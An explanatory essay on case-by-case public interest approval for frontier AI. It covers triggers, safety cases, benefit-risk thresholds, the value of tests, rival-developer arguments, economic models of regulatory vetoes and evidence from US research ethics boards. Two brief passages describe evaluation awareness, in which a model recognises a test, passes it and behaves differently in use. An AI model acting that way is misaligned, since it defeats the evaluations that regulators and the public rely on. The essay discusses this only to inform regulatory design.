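# Case-by-case public interest approval for high-risk AI development

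## What case-by-case public interest approval is

Under case-by-case public interest approval, a risky project is illegal until a public authority examines it and finds that its benefit to society justifies its risk. The authority judges each project separately, on its own facts. Governments regulate some new reactors, hazardous chemicals and genetically modified organisms in roughly this way. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have also proposed approval regimes for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached). The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) quote Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who called for such a regime for AI at a US congressional hearing in 2023 and said it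 should balance risks against benefits.

### One application, followed through

Suppose a company wants to train a large general-purpose model and expects it to speed up the search for new drugs. The model's knowledge of chemistry could also help someone make a weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system produced over 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons.

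The law needs a trigger that covers this project but not a student's chatbot. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for AI approval based mainly on how US regulators certify aircraft designs, would require approval for any model whose training will take more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The regulator could also include a smaller model if its design is unusual. Belfield (2025) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a government would do better to look at dangerous capabilities directly, but that developers often learn of these only after training. Computation is a rough proxy for danger, because a smaller model with better chemistry data could fall below the threshold and still be more dangerous than one above it.

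The developer applies for approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug regulation the applicant is the "sponsor", the firm that prepares and submits the file, even if another firm discovered the molecule. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence leaves the regulator unsure, the regulator refuses approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes this burden as a duty to make a safety case before development begins. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

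In *Certified Safe*, the file has five parts: the model's design and training data, a training schedule, forecasts of the model's capabilities at set points during training, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres. For the chemistry model, the forecasts matter most. The company must predict how good the model will become at designing molecules, including toxic ones, and the regulator checks the prediction against the model as it trains. The company pays for unnecessary safeguards if it forecasts too much capability, and risks a halt in the middle of an expensive training run if it forecasts too little. None of the five parts describes the expected benefit to the public.

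Approval regimes differ in who decides. *Certified Safe* proposes a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials. In the EU, the European Commission decides on chemicals and must take account of opinions from two expert committees. In the UK, a government minister decides on new types of reactor.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993), which governs the release of genetically modified organisms, lets the authorities prescribe technical procedures, demand insurance and set a time limit on the permission. For the chemistry model, comparable conditions might restrict access to vetted laboratories and require the company to log questions about toxic agents. The Norwegian authorities may also withdraw a permission if the risk proves greater than they foresaw or if new technology makes it possible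 to reduce the risk, so a company can lose its permission even though nothing has gone wrong. Withdrawal is less effective for AI once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot call the copies back.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call the general form of this policy "approval regulation". A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Many rules have only one of these elements, either keeping firms out of a market without learning anything from tests or requiring tests without giving the regulator power to act on a bad result.

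The veto and the testing strengthen each other. A regulator with a veto can dictate how firms run their tests, because it needs particular results to decide and a firm that ignores its instructions doesn't get permission. The tests give the regulator evidence on which to base a refusal. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the regime's cost comes from the tests rather than the decision.

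Case-by-case approval also affects how companies behave over the long term. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from their old ones, so even a profitable company depends on approvals it has yet to receive. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a good reputation with the regulator can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. AI developers, who also depend on their next model, would have much the same reason to behave well and to court the regulator.

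The definition does not specify what the regulator must find before granting approval. Approval regulation can be based on safety alone, as it is in most designs for AI.

### Neighbouring tools

A government can license a firm once, as it does with banks, instead of judging each project. Anderljung and colleagues point out that an AI licence could cover either an activity or an entity. Under an entity licence, the company would prove its competence and could then train the chemistry model and later models without further approval. The regulator could revoke the licence, but it would not rule on the chemistry model itself.

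Conformity assessment is a check, often by the maker, that a product meets requirements written in advance. The EU's AI Act relies on it for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's published text of Article 43, which does not include the 2026 amendments, providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list assess their own systems, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) distinguishes conformity assessment from authorisation, since showing that a system meets the requirements does not settle whether a particular public body should have permission to use it in a particular way.

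Notification requires a firm to tell the government what it is doing, but the firm doesn't need permission to continue. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results but gave nobody the power to block the models. Notification can still be a first step toward approval. Belfield describes a path in which companies first announce large training runs, later submit risk assessments for them, and finally wait for a regulator's approval, as they already must for some hazardous biological experiments and for rocket launches.

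Liability applies only after harm has occurred, but the prospect of it can make a company more careful beforehand. If someone used the chemistry model to poison people, the victims could sue the company for damages. This prospect gives the company much less reason to be careful when the damage would exceed everything it owns. Liability and approval can operate together. For example, under the Gene Technology Act, whoever is responsible for an organism's release must pay for the damage it does, regardless of fault and even if they had permission to release it.

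An outright ban with exceptions comes closest to case-by-case approval. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, with exceptions for certain purposes, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces those exceptions to a balance between the harm and important public interests. The legislature struck that balance for everyone in the text of the law. Norway's ban on cloning animals, by contrast, is a narrow form of case-by-case approval. A ministry may exempt a research project on application, after weighing the expected benefits against the animals' suffering, but it can never exempt the cloning of primates.

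### Training, internal use and release

A regulator could require the company to get permission before training the chemistry model, before letting its own staff use it in their work, and before giving outsiders access.

The argument for requiring approval before training starts from the risk that a trained model will be stolen. A drug that fails in trials sits on a shelf and threatens hardly anyone, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model. One precedent for requiring permission this early is that builders of experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before test flights. Approval before training is difficult, however, because the model does not yet exist and the regulator has only forecasts to judge.

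Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why it should have its own approval step. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or let them launch training runs. In the example, the company's chemists might work with a version that answers every question about nerve agents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. A law that applies only after release can therefore miss the period in which the most capable model runs with the fewest safeguards. Kwon and Casper find this gap in a 2025 US federal bill, under which enforcement would begin only when a developer releases a system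 externally.

The comparison with drug approval fits best at release, because there is a finished model to test. If the results are poor, the regulator has options short of refusal, and Belfield lists further tests, stronger safeguards and more training. The evidence is better at later gates, but by then part of the risk has already been taken. Regulators with only one gate must choose between acting before that risk is taken and waiting for better evidence. *Certified Safe* puts one gate before training and another before deployment, and names covert internal use as one way a firm might evade them.

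### Safety tests and public interest tests

A public interest test assesses whether a project's benefit to society justifies its risk, and not only whether the project meets fixed technical rules. It differs from a safety test, which assesses whether the risk is low enough. Article 60 of the European Union's chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, contains both tests in its 2016 text. The Commission must authorise the use of a listed hazardous substance if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled. Otherwise, the Commission may authorise the use only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. For some substances, including certain ones for which no safe threshold can be determined, only this second route is open.

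Approval based on benefits, once the exception, has become the usual route. *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021), by the environmental campaign group ClientEarth, reports that the great majority of applicants cannot demonstrate adequate control and so have to argue from benefit.

The choice of test would change the outcome for the chemistry model. Under a pure safety test, the regulator would refuse it if the weapons risk were too high, however many medicines it might yield, and would approve a harmless model that was no use to anyone. Under a test like the one in REACH, the regulator would also weigh the medicines and consider alternatives. If a narrower model could find the same drugs without broad knowledge of poisons, the regulator should refuse the company's application. REACH also directs the Commission to consider the consequences of a refusal. A pure safety test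 addresses only the risk of approving a harmful project, but a regulator can also err by refusing a beneficial one.

A law can also combine the two tests. Norway's Act allows a release only when there is no risk of adverse effects on health or the environment, and then gives considerable weight to benefit to society. It is not entirely clear how these requirements fit together. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board has set out a reading in which lack of benefit alone can justify refusal, and a large benefit can relax the requirement of no harm. The chemistry model would fail under the Act's strict wording but might pass under the Board's reading.

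Britain has separate institutions judge a reactor's overall benefit and its safety. In the UK government's 2026 *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, a minister weighed a new small reactor's lower carbon emissions and economic gains against its radiation, waste and environmental damage, and found that the benefits outweighed the detriments. Specialist regulators control safety in detail at later stages.

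AI law has little case-by-case public interest approval so far. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) finds that the AI Act has no mechanism for assessing societal benefits alongside risks. Writing one would be hard, partly because "the public interest" has no fixed content. *Impact Matters!* (2026) reports that many theorists think people must define it anew for each issue. That is a good argument for deciding case by case, but it also means that two honest regulators could disagree about the same file.

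### Four yardsticks

Consistency is how far similar applications get similar decisions, across reviewers and over time. The best evidence comes from giving the same application to several reviewers and counting how often they agree. If that isn't possible, one can compare decisions on similar projects and check whether the published reasons explain the differences. This is weak evidence on its own, because no two projects are identical and a regulator can nearly always find a distinction. Vague criteria are also a sign of inconsistency. ChemSec, another campaign group, complains that the EU committee that advises on socio-economic benefit has no clear criteria for judging whether an alternative to a chemical is feasible.

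Capture is when a regulator's decisions are bent towards the interests of those it regulates. Political control is when politicians bend those decisions. A high approval rate proves neither, because weak applicants may not apply and the regulator may have required improvements before approving the rest. Stronger signs are that better-connected firms get more favourable decisions on equal evidence, or that the regulator cannot check what applicants tell it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise is easier to capture for this second reason. Evidence in a regime's favour would include refusals of powerful applicants that it upheld under pressure. These signs can be hard to interpret, as in the British reactor decision. The UK government had said it expected to consult the public again on the proposed decision, but dropped the plan on the grounds that the evidence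 was so clear. This could have happened because the case was strong or because the minister had already decided.

Throughput is how many applications a regulator can decide in a given time, and how long each one waits. Total time from filing to decision is a better measure of the wait than official deadlines, which can understate it. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Case handling times* gives the authorities 90 working days to decide, but the clock stops whenever they ask the applicant for more information. The British reactor application arrived in July 2024 and was still out for consultation on 1 December 2025, at least sixteen months later, with the detailed safety regulation still to come. Delaying a beneficial project does some of the same harm as wrongly refusing it, so faster decisions are an advantage if the regulator still scrutinises applications properly.

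Fit with frontier AI concerns whether a regime that works elsewhere would also work on these models. That depends on conditions such as a clearly defined product, measurable risks and tests the regulator can observe. A regime scores well if it has coped with products that change after approval or with harms nobody had seen before, and badly if its success depends on long experience with the same few kinds of injury. Chemicals and reactors have no counterpart to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that detects a test can pass it and then behave differently once it is in use.

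## How a regulator could weigh benefit against risk

The simplest public interest test compares two expected values. Suppose the chemistry model will bring society a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if disaster strikes, and that the probability of disaster is q. If the regulator refuses, society gets neither. Approval is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × B > q × L,

which is the same as requiring q to be less than B / (B + L).

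If the benefit is $20 billion and the loss from a disaster is $10 trillion, the threshold is 20 / 10,020, or about 0.2%. The regulator should therefore approve the model only if the chance of disaster is below roughly one in 500. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

When the loss is much larger than the benefit, the threshold is almost exactly B divided by L. Doubling the benefit doubles the risk worth taking, and a loss ten times as large cuts it to a tenth. Under this rule, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay more than $10 billion to avoid that gamble, and a regulator acting for them would set a lower threshold.

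### What a test is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance, before any testing, that the system will cause the disaster if approved. That is five times the threshold, so the regulator should refuse unless it gets better evidence.

The company now runs a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 100,000 such systems, 100 of the 1,000 dangerous ones would pass, as would 89,100 of the 99,000 safe ones. About 0.11% of the systems that pass (100 of 89,200) would be dangerous, so the regulator should approve a model that passes.

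If the test catches only 60% of dangerous systems, 400 pass and the risk after a pass is about 0.45%, so the regulator should still refuse approval. With these stakes, a test has to catch about 82% of dangerous systems before a pass can change the decision. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, lowers the detection rate, possibly without anyone noticing.

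Approving every system that passes the better test gains society about $7.8 billion per application on average, compared with refusing every application, so the test is worth paying for up to that amount. The weaker test is worth nothing, because the regulator would refuse whatever the result. The better test fails 10,800 of the 100,000 systems, and 9,900 of those, more than nine in ten, are safe. The regulator is still right to refuse them all, because a system that fails has an 8% chance of being dangerous.

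*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) treats AI approval as a problem in signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding how much evidence should set off an alarm. The right cutoff depends on how common dangerous systems are and on the relative costs of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. On the figures above, the regulator should approve a system only if a safe system would be at least five times as likely as a dangerous one to produce the evidence. A safe system is nine times as likely to pass the better test, which meets this standard, but only 2.25 times as likely to pass the weaker test, which does not. Statisticians have used similar reasoning to ask how strict the evidence standard for new drugs should be.

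### Fifty approvals

Suppose the regulator approves fifty projects, each with a 0.1% risk of disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, even though each project met the regulator's risk threshold.

This may not be a mistake. If each project has the same stakes as the chemistry model, the fifty together have expected benefits of about $1 trillion and expected losses of about $500 billion, so the programme passes the same test as each project. But that sum is right only if benefits keep adding up, and the fiftieth chemistry model will probably find fewer new drugs than the first. A disaster could also destroy what earlier projects had achieved. And people who accept a one-in-a-thousand gamble may reject a one-in-twenty gamble on the same terms.

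To keep the chance of any disaster across all fifty projects to 1%, the regulator would have to limit each one to about 0.02%, a tenth of the single-project threshold. Officials who review one application at a time cannot set that limit, because it depends on how many others will arrive. They would need a cap on total risk and a way of counting each approved project's risk toward it.

The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. If the fifty developers use the same training method, or the same test with a blind spot, their failures will tend to happen together. The chance of at least one disaster is then lower than 4.9%, but many disasters at once are much more likely.

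A single application raises a similar problem, because one model can carry several risks with no common unit, such as a chance of mass poisoning, a rise in fraud and a loss of privacy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them. The paper adds that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

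### Whose benefits and losses count

The threshold depends heavily on whose gains and losses it includes. Suppose the company that makes the chemistry model would keep $5 billion of the benefit as profit and could lose at most its full value of $100 billion. Suppose also that its home country would receive all the benefit but bear only a tenth of the loss.

| Who is counted | Benefit | Loss | Highest acceptable risk |
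|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $5 billion | $100 billion | 4.8% |
| Its home country | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2.0% |
| Everyone | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |

The basic case for having a regulator is that a perfectly rational company would accept about 24 times as much risk as the world should want it to. But a national regulator that counts only its own citizens would still accept ten times as much as the world should want, and on the 1% starting estimate it would approve the model without any test. The same problem arises with people not yet born, because no regulator hears from them. Kaivanto's costs are meant to cover harm to later generations as well as the present one.

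A regulator can't weigh every loss against benefits. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for public goods and for harms that nobody can price, and both are central to frontier AI. Kaivanto discusses "protected values", which people refuse to trade for any benefit. Norway's ban on cloning primates, which applies however large the benefit, seems to rest on a value of this kind. A public interest test can respect such values only by making them conditions that every project must meet, regardless of its benefits.

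### "A rival will build it anyway"

Applicants can argue that refusal achieves nothing because someone else will build the same system. The argument has some merit, since refusing one applicant does not guarantee that the system won't be built. How it affects the decision depends on what the rival would do if the regulator approved the application.

Suppose approval would lead the rival to give up, and the rival's model would be just as useful and just as dangerous. Approval then adds less benefit and less risk than it seemed to, because the rival might have supplied the same benefit or caused the same disaster. Benefit and risk shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold does not change.

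The argument is much stronger if the rival is more dangerous. Suppose the applicant's model has passed only the weaker test, so its risk is 0.45% and its expected net cost to society is about $25 billion. An untested rival with a 1% risk has an expected net cost of about $80 billion. If refusing the applicant created more than about a 31% chance that this rival would take its place, the regulator should approve a model it would otherwise refuse.

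Taken literally, though, "anyway" means that the rival will go ahead whatever the regulator decides. Approval then cannot prevent the rival's disaster, and the regulator should ask what a second model adds. It may add little risk of misuse, because a poisoner who can already use one model gains little from another. But it does add another chance that a developer will lose control of its system. The second model's benefit is also smaller, because the rival's model will find many of the same drugs.

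Some companies already reason this way about their own products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Ziosi and colleagues call the general approach marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and report that developers choose different baselines, including their competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last and becomes the baseline for the next, so total risk climbs without any single decision looking wrong. A regulator can guard against this by measuring every release against a baseline fixed at one date.

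A regulator should also ask where the rival is. A domestic competitor needs the same permission, so the regulator can refuse both. The argument is strong only if the rival project is foreign or hidden, and Carpenter and Ezell say both kinds could undermine approval at home. They add that frontier training takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect a hidden project. The applicant should provide evidence that a particular rival exists and is close behind, because otherwise any two companies could each win approval by citing the other.

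### How firms respond to a veto

In practice the company decides how much to test, when to stop and whether to apply, with the regulator's likely answer in mind. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this interaction.

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) describe a firm that pays for tests whose results everyone can see. The firm profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from a good product and loses from a bad one, so its break-even point is the threshold derived above. If the firm may apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the firm stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches that threshold.

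The regulator does better if it can send the firm back for more evidence. Because the firm pays for the testing, the regulator sets the bar for approval above the point where expected benefits equal expected harms. But a higher bar makes testing less worthwhile for the firm, which gives up sooner when early results are discouraging. A veto therefore leads to more testing of promising products and less testing of doubtful ones, some of which would have turned out well.

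Henry and Ottaviani show that firms and the regulator both gain if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard. Firms then persist through poor early results, and the regulator gets evidence it would not otherwise have seen. The commitment is hard to keep, because the regulator is tempted to ask for more evidence once good results arrive.

Which errors occur depends on what testing costs. If tests were free and delay did no harm, a firm in control would cause no wrongful refusals but too many wrongful approvals, and a regulator committed to a standard would make neither error. When tests are expensive, firms abandon good products too early under every arrangement, and the problem is worse when the regulator has more power. If the costs are high enough, society is better off leaving the firm in control. This last result holds only if the regulator can see the tests,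 or can at least verify what the firm shows it and knows how long the firm has been testing. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators have this much insight into AI developers, many of whom are reluctant to share information about their models.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model which products firms submit when they start out knowing more about them than the regulator does. Firms with strong products and a good first result tend to apply early, while the others test further or drop out. The regulator's veto deters firms from submitting the worst products. It works less well on products just below the standard, because their makers apply alongside firms whose products meet it and the regulator often can't tell them apart. The regulator's best response is to refuse some of these applications unpredictably, so that weak applicants can't count on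 approval. As a result, it rejects some products that meet the standard and approves some that don't.

The regulator's errors favor different firms depending on how long they have tested. After short testing, wrongful approvals are more likely for firms that can test cheaply, which are usually large. After long testing, they are more likely for small firms, because a small firm that has kept paying for expensive tests appears to believe in its product. Wrongful refusals follow the opposite pattern.

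Carpenter and Ting checked the predictions about wrongful approval against FDA records, using later safety warnings and withdrawals in other countries as signs of error. Among large firms with long development times, wrongful approvals did become rarer as firms got bigger. The prediction for short development times had weaker support. Carpenter and Ting did not try to measure wrongful refusals, partly because there is almost no evidence of the good a drug would have done if every country wrongly refused it. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of human testing, firms had submitted only 2,789 to the FDA. Many of the others were surely bad or unfinished, but a regulator's list of refusals shows only part of what its veto prevents.

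### When the probability is a guess

The calculation depends on q, which nobody knows for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list what might go wrong but cannot assign probabilities, from radical uncertainty, in which the list is also incomplete. Drug regulators rarely face either in full, because researchers have studied injuries such as liver damage for decades and know how to measure them. Banks' stress tests before 2008 are a warning for AI. Their designers did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because they had not imagined one.

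Small disagreements about q can decide the outcome. Suppose the chemistry model passes the better test. An expert who put the risk at 1% beforehand should vote to approve, while one who started at 2% should now estimate about 0.23% and vote to refuse. For a disaster that has never happened, no past cases can show which of them is right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions.

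Despite this objection, the regulator must still say yes or no, and on these stakes an approval amounts to a bet that q is below 0.2%. But it need not settle on one estimate. It could use robust decision making, a method planners use for climate risks, to test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods are largely untested on frontier AI.

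Kaivanto separates three strengths of the precautionary principle. The weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as case-by-case approval already does. The strongest forbids the activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur, which no test of a general-purpose model could show. Kaivanto argues that only the weak version allows a regulator to weigh benefit against risk, because it still counts the benefits lost by stopping an activity. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator should not impose the tightest restriction merely because someone can imagine a world-ending outcome, and should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

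**Risk ceilings.** A regulator can also set a maximum risk that applies however large the benefit. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. With a ceiling, the regulator doesn't have to estimate benefits and can apply one limit to many projects together. The regulator still needs a risk estimate to compare with the limit, and there is far less experience to base one on in AI than in aviation. AI developers mostly set limits on capabilities instead, which are easier to test but reveal little about who might misuse a model or how. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin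 to cover such gaps. If the regulator applied a tenfold margin to the 0.2% threshold, even the model that passed the better test would fail.

**Staged approval.** A small trial limits the possible loss as well as producing evidence. Suppose the company first offers the chemistry model only to a few vetted laboratories, where it could bring $1 billion in benefits and do at most $50 billion of damage. The threshold for the trial is about 2%, so the regulator could allow it on the original 1% estimate, before any test. Kaivanto thinks regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length, can work this way for particular uses of a general-purpose model but not for the model itself. The method also depends on the limit holding, because if someone steals the model during the trial, the damage could exceed $50 billion.

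If the regulator can withdraw an approval, it can approve on weaker evidence and learn from use. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, find that the regulator should be lenient, both in approving and in withdrawing, when a good product would benefit society much more than it benefits the firm. In their model, however, harm builds up while the product is on the market, so withdrawal stops it. A disaster that strikes all at once leaves no time for withdrawal, so for that kind of risk the regulator has to get the first decision right. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that reveal their effects only once they are under way and are hard to undo, and work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation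 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the rules themselves may be easier to reverse in AI than elsewhere, which is a reason to try an approval regime and revise it.

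## Research ethics boards

In the United States, researchers who want to study people usually need approval first from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs each study's risks against its benefits. Congress made such boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors at Tuskegee had followed hundreds of Black men for decades without offering penicillin to those who had syphilis. Large studies long needed approval from a separate board at each site, so researchers have been able to compare how dozens of boards handled the same application. This is more direct evidence on consistency than a country with a single regulator normally produces.

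### How a board decides

Federally funded studies fall under the Common Rule, a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with 19 other federal departments and agencies. The FDA applies similar rules to trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the review process in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflict of interest.

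The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. Some work, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt, although under federal guidance researchers should not decide this themselves. One experienced board member can do an expedited review of certain kinds of study that pose minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine medical examination. Riskier studies go to the full board, which needs a majority of its members present, including a non-scientist. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and must review approved studies again at least once a year.

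The board checks that the researchers will choose participants fairly, protect their data and tell them enough to give informed consent. It must also check that risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to yield (section 46.111 of the federal rules, eCFR). The rules set no figure for a reasonable risk and give no formula for weighing injuries against discoveries, so each board has to use its own judgment.

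The same paragraph excludes the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, from the risks that boards should count. This makes the test lopsided, because a board may count the value of a study's findings for everyone as a benefit but may not count the harm that people could do with those findings as a risk.

Suppose the company with the chemistry model recruits volunteers to test whether the model helps them plan a poisoning. A board would consider the volunteers' stress, their privacy and any danger in the laboratory, and would count the knowledge gained as a benefit. On the ordinary reading of the rule, it would leave out the chance that a stranger reads the results and poisons someone. If the company trains the model without studying any people, a board probably has nothing to review. Stanford's board, for example, does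 not treat research on an algorithm as research on human subjects.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. Board members who can judge whether a dose is safe may know little about how a finding will affect society, and a board with a wider remit could block a study because its members disliked the policies it might support. But the exclusion has kept boards from judging effects on society for decades. Their record is therefore useful evidence of how committees apply a vague balancing test, but it provides almost no evidence of whether they could balance the benefits and dangers of a frontier model. Federal review of hazardous pathogen research is closer to that task because it considers how the results could be misused.

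### One protocol, many boards

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports on the ethics review of one study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study was designed to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 required full board review. One site exempted it, although it did not qualify, and another rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted on those changes.

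All the sites had the same protocol, department and federal rules, yet fewer than a quarter chose the review track that the rules indicated. The sites disagreed mostly about how much scrutiny the study needed, and only one rejected it. But the study was low-risk and observed ordinary care. Boards might disagree more about a dangerous experiment, because its risks and benefits are harder to weigh, or less, because they would all send it to the full board.

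European evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret, since boards in different countries may simply be following different laws. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* examines the approval of an observational study of traumatic brain injury, which included patients who could not consent for themselves. Procedures varied between boards, and the paper suggests that poorly aligned national laws were the likely cause.

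*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 empirical studies of US boards. It found much evidence that boards differ, but very little on whether they protect research participants. That lack of evidence also makes it harder to interpret disagreements between boards. In the Veterans Affairs study, 31 sites wanted a full review and ten didn't, and the counts alone cannot show which group was mistaken. The regulation settles that question, but it can't settle whether a given risk is "reasonable".

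### Local knowledge

Defenders of local review say some of this variation is healthy. A hospital's own board knows the patients, the staff and the researcher applying. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, which is based on interviews, describes how long-standing relationships at local boards let researchers settle problems in informal conversations. A distant federal official would probably have to answer formally. A local board may also know that a particular clinic is short of nurses, or that people nearby have reason to distrust researchers.

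Much of the evidence does not fit the idea that local knowledge explains the variation between boards. If that idea were right, boards would differ where local facts differ, and their demands would make the study safer for local people. But whether a study qualifies for expedited review depends mainly on what the researchers plan to do, which was the same at all 43 Veterans Affairs sites. A request that raises the risk to participants is also hard to defend on local grounds.

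Boards also disagree about plain administrative wording. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that a requirement to report unexpected problems "promptly" can mean within 24 hours at one institution, five business days at another and ten calendar days at a third. It is hard to see how local conditions would justify these differences.

Extensive local review can also leave a study largely unchanged. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a project in which nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages. The essential procedures never changed substantially, and the paper concludes that this work had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. No participant was harmed, but that is weak evidence, since few people would expect an observational study to cause harm under any system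 of review.

Part of the case for local review still holds. Consent forms may need to fit local languages and laws, and according to the brain injury study, national sovereignty and local culture limit how far Europe can harmonise. But a central board can ask local people for this information without giving each of them a separate vote, and the interview study suggests arrangements of that kind. The case for local review is weaker still for the release of a general-purpose AI model, because everyone gets the same model at once, but it is stronger for a hospital's decision to use that model on its own patients.

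### Review times and the single board

A single review is fairly quick compared with the British reactor decision, which took at least sixteen months. GAO cites a RAND Corporation study of 263 government, hospital and university boards in 2017 and 2018. For research that needed full-board review, the average time from submission to final approval ranged from about 25 days at government boards to about 44 days at university boards.

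The delay grows when a study needs many boards, because it cannot start everywhere until the slowest one has answered. Each board may also ask for changes that the others have to see. Green and colleagues spent about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months on board approvals alone. *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, which draws on 52 studies, sensibly counts a demand on researchers as a burden only if it adds nothing to the protection of participants. By that standard, the thirtieth board's questions are probably a burden, though the first board's may not be.

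*A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) repeats a government inspector's verdict that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". In 2006, the FDA recommended that multi-site trials use a single board. From 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, expected the multi-site studies it funded to do so. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required a single board for most studies that involve several US institutions.

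Using one board for all sites removes disagreement within a study, but similar studies can still go to different boards and get different answers. People also no longer see what the other boards would have decided. A mistake by the single board affects every site, whereas if 43 boards review a protocol, one may notice a danger and warn the rest.

Institutions also still use their own application forms to collect much the same information, according to the workshop behind the paper on single-board review. Workshop participants asked the agencies to study when a single board saves effort and to allow exceptions when it does not. According to GAO, it is unclear how the move to single-board review has affected the protection of research participants.

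### Boards with something to gain

Most boards belong to an institution whose research they review. In 2021, 56% of the roughly 2,300 active US boards were at universities. Universities receive money for the research their boards approve, and board members may have to rule on a colleague's project. Conflict-of-interest rules help only if members follow them, and some do not. GAO cites a 2015 study of board members at academic institutions, in which a quarter of those who reported a conflict had voted on a project it affected, and 20% had not always disclosed it.

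Commercial boards have a different conflict, because their revenue comes from reviewing studies. GAO calls them independent boards, since they have no tie to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, and a few are not-for-profit. They make up 2% of US boards, but their share of the drug research in the FDA's records rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the later figures by disrupting university and hospital research. Investors have bought and merged many of these boards. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the records.

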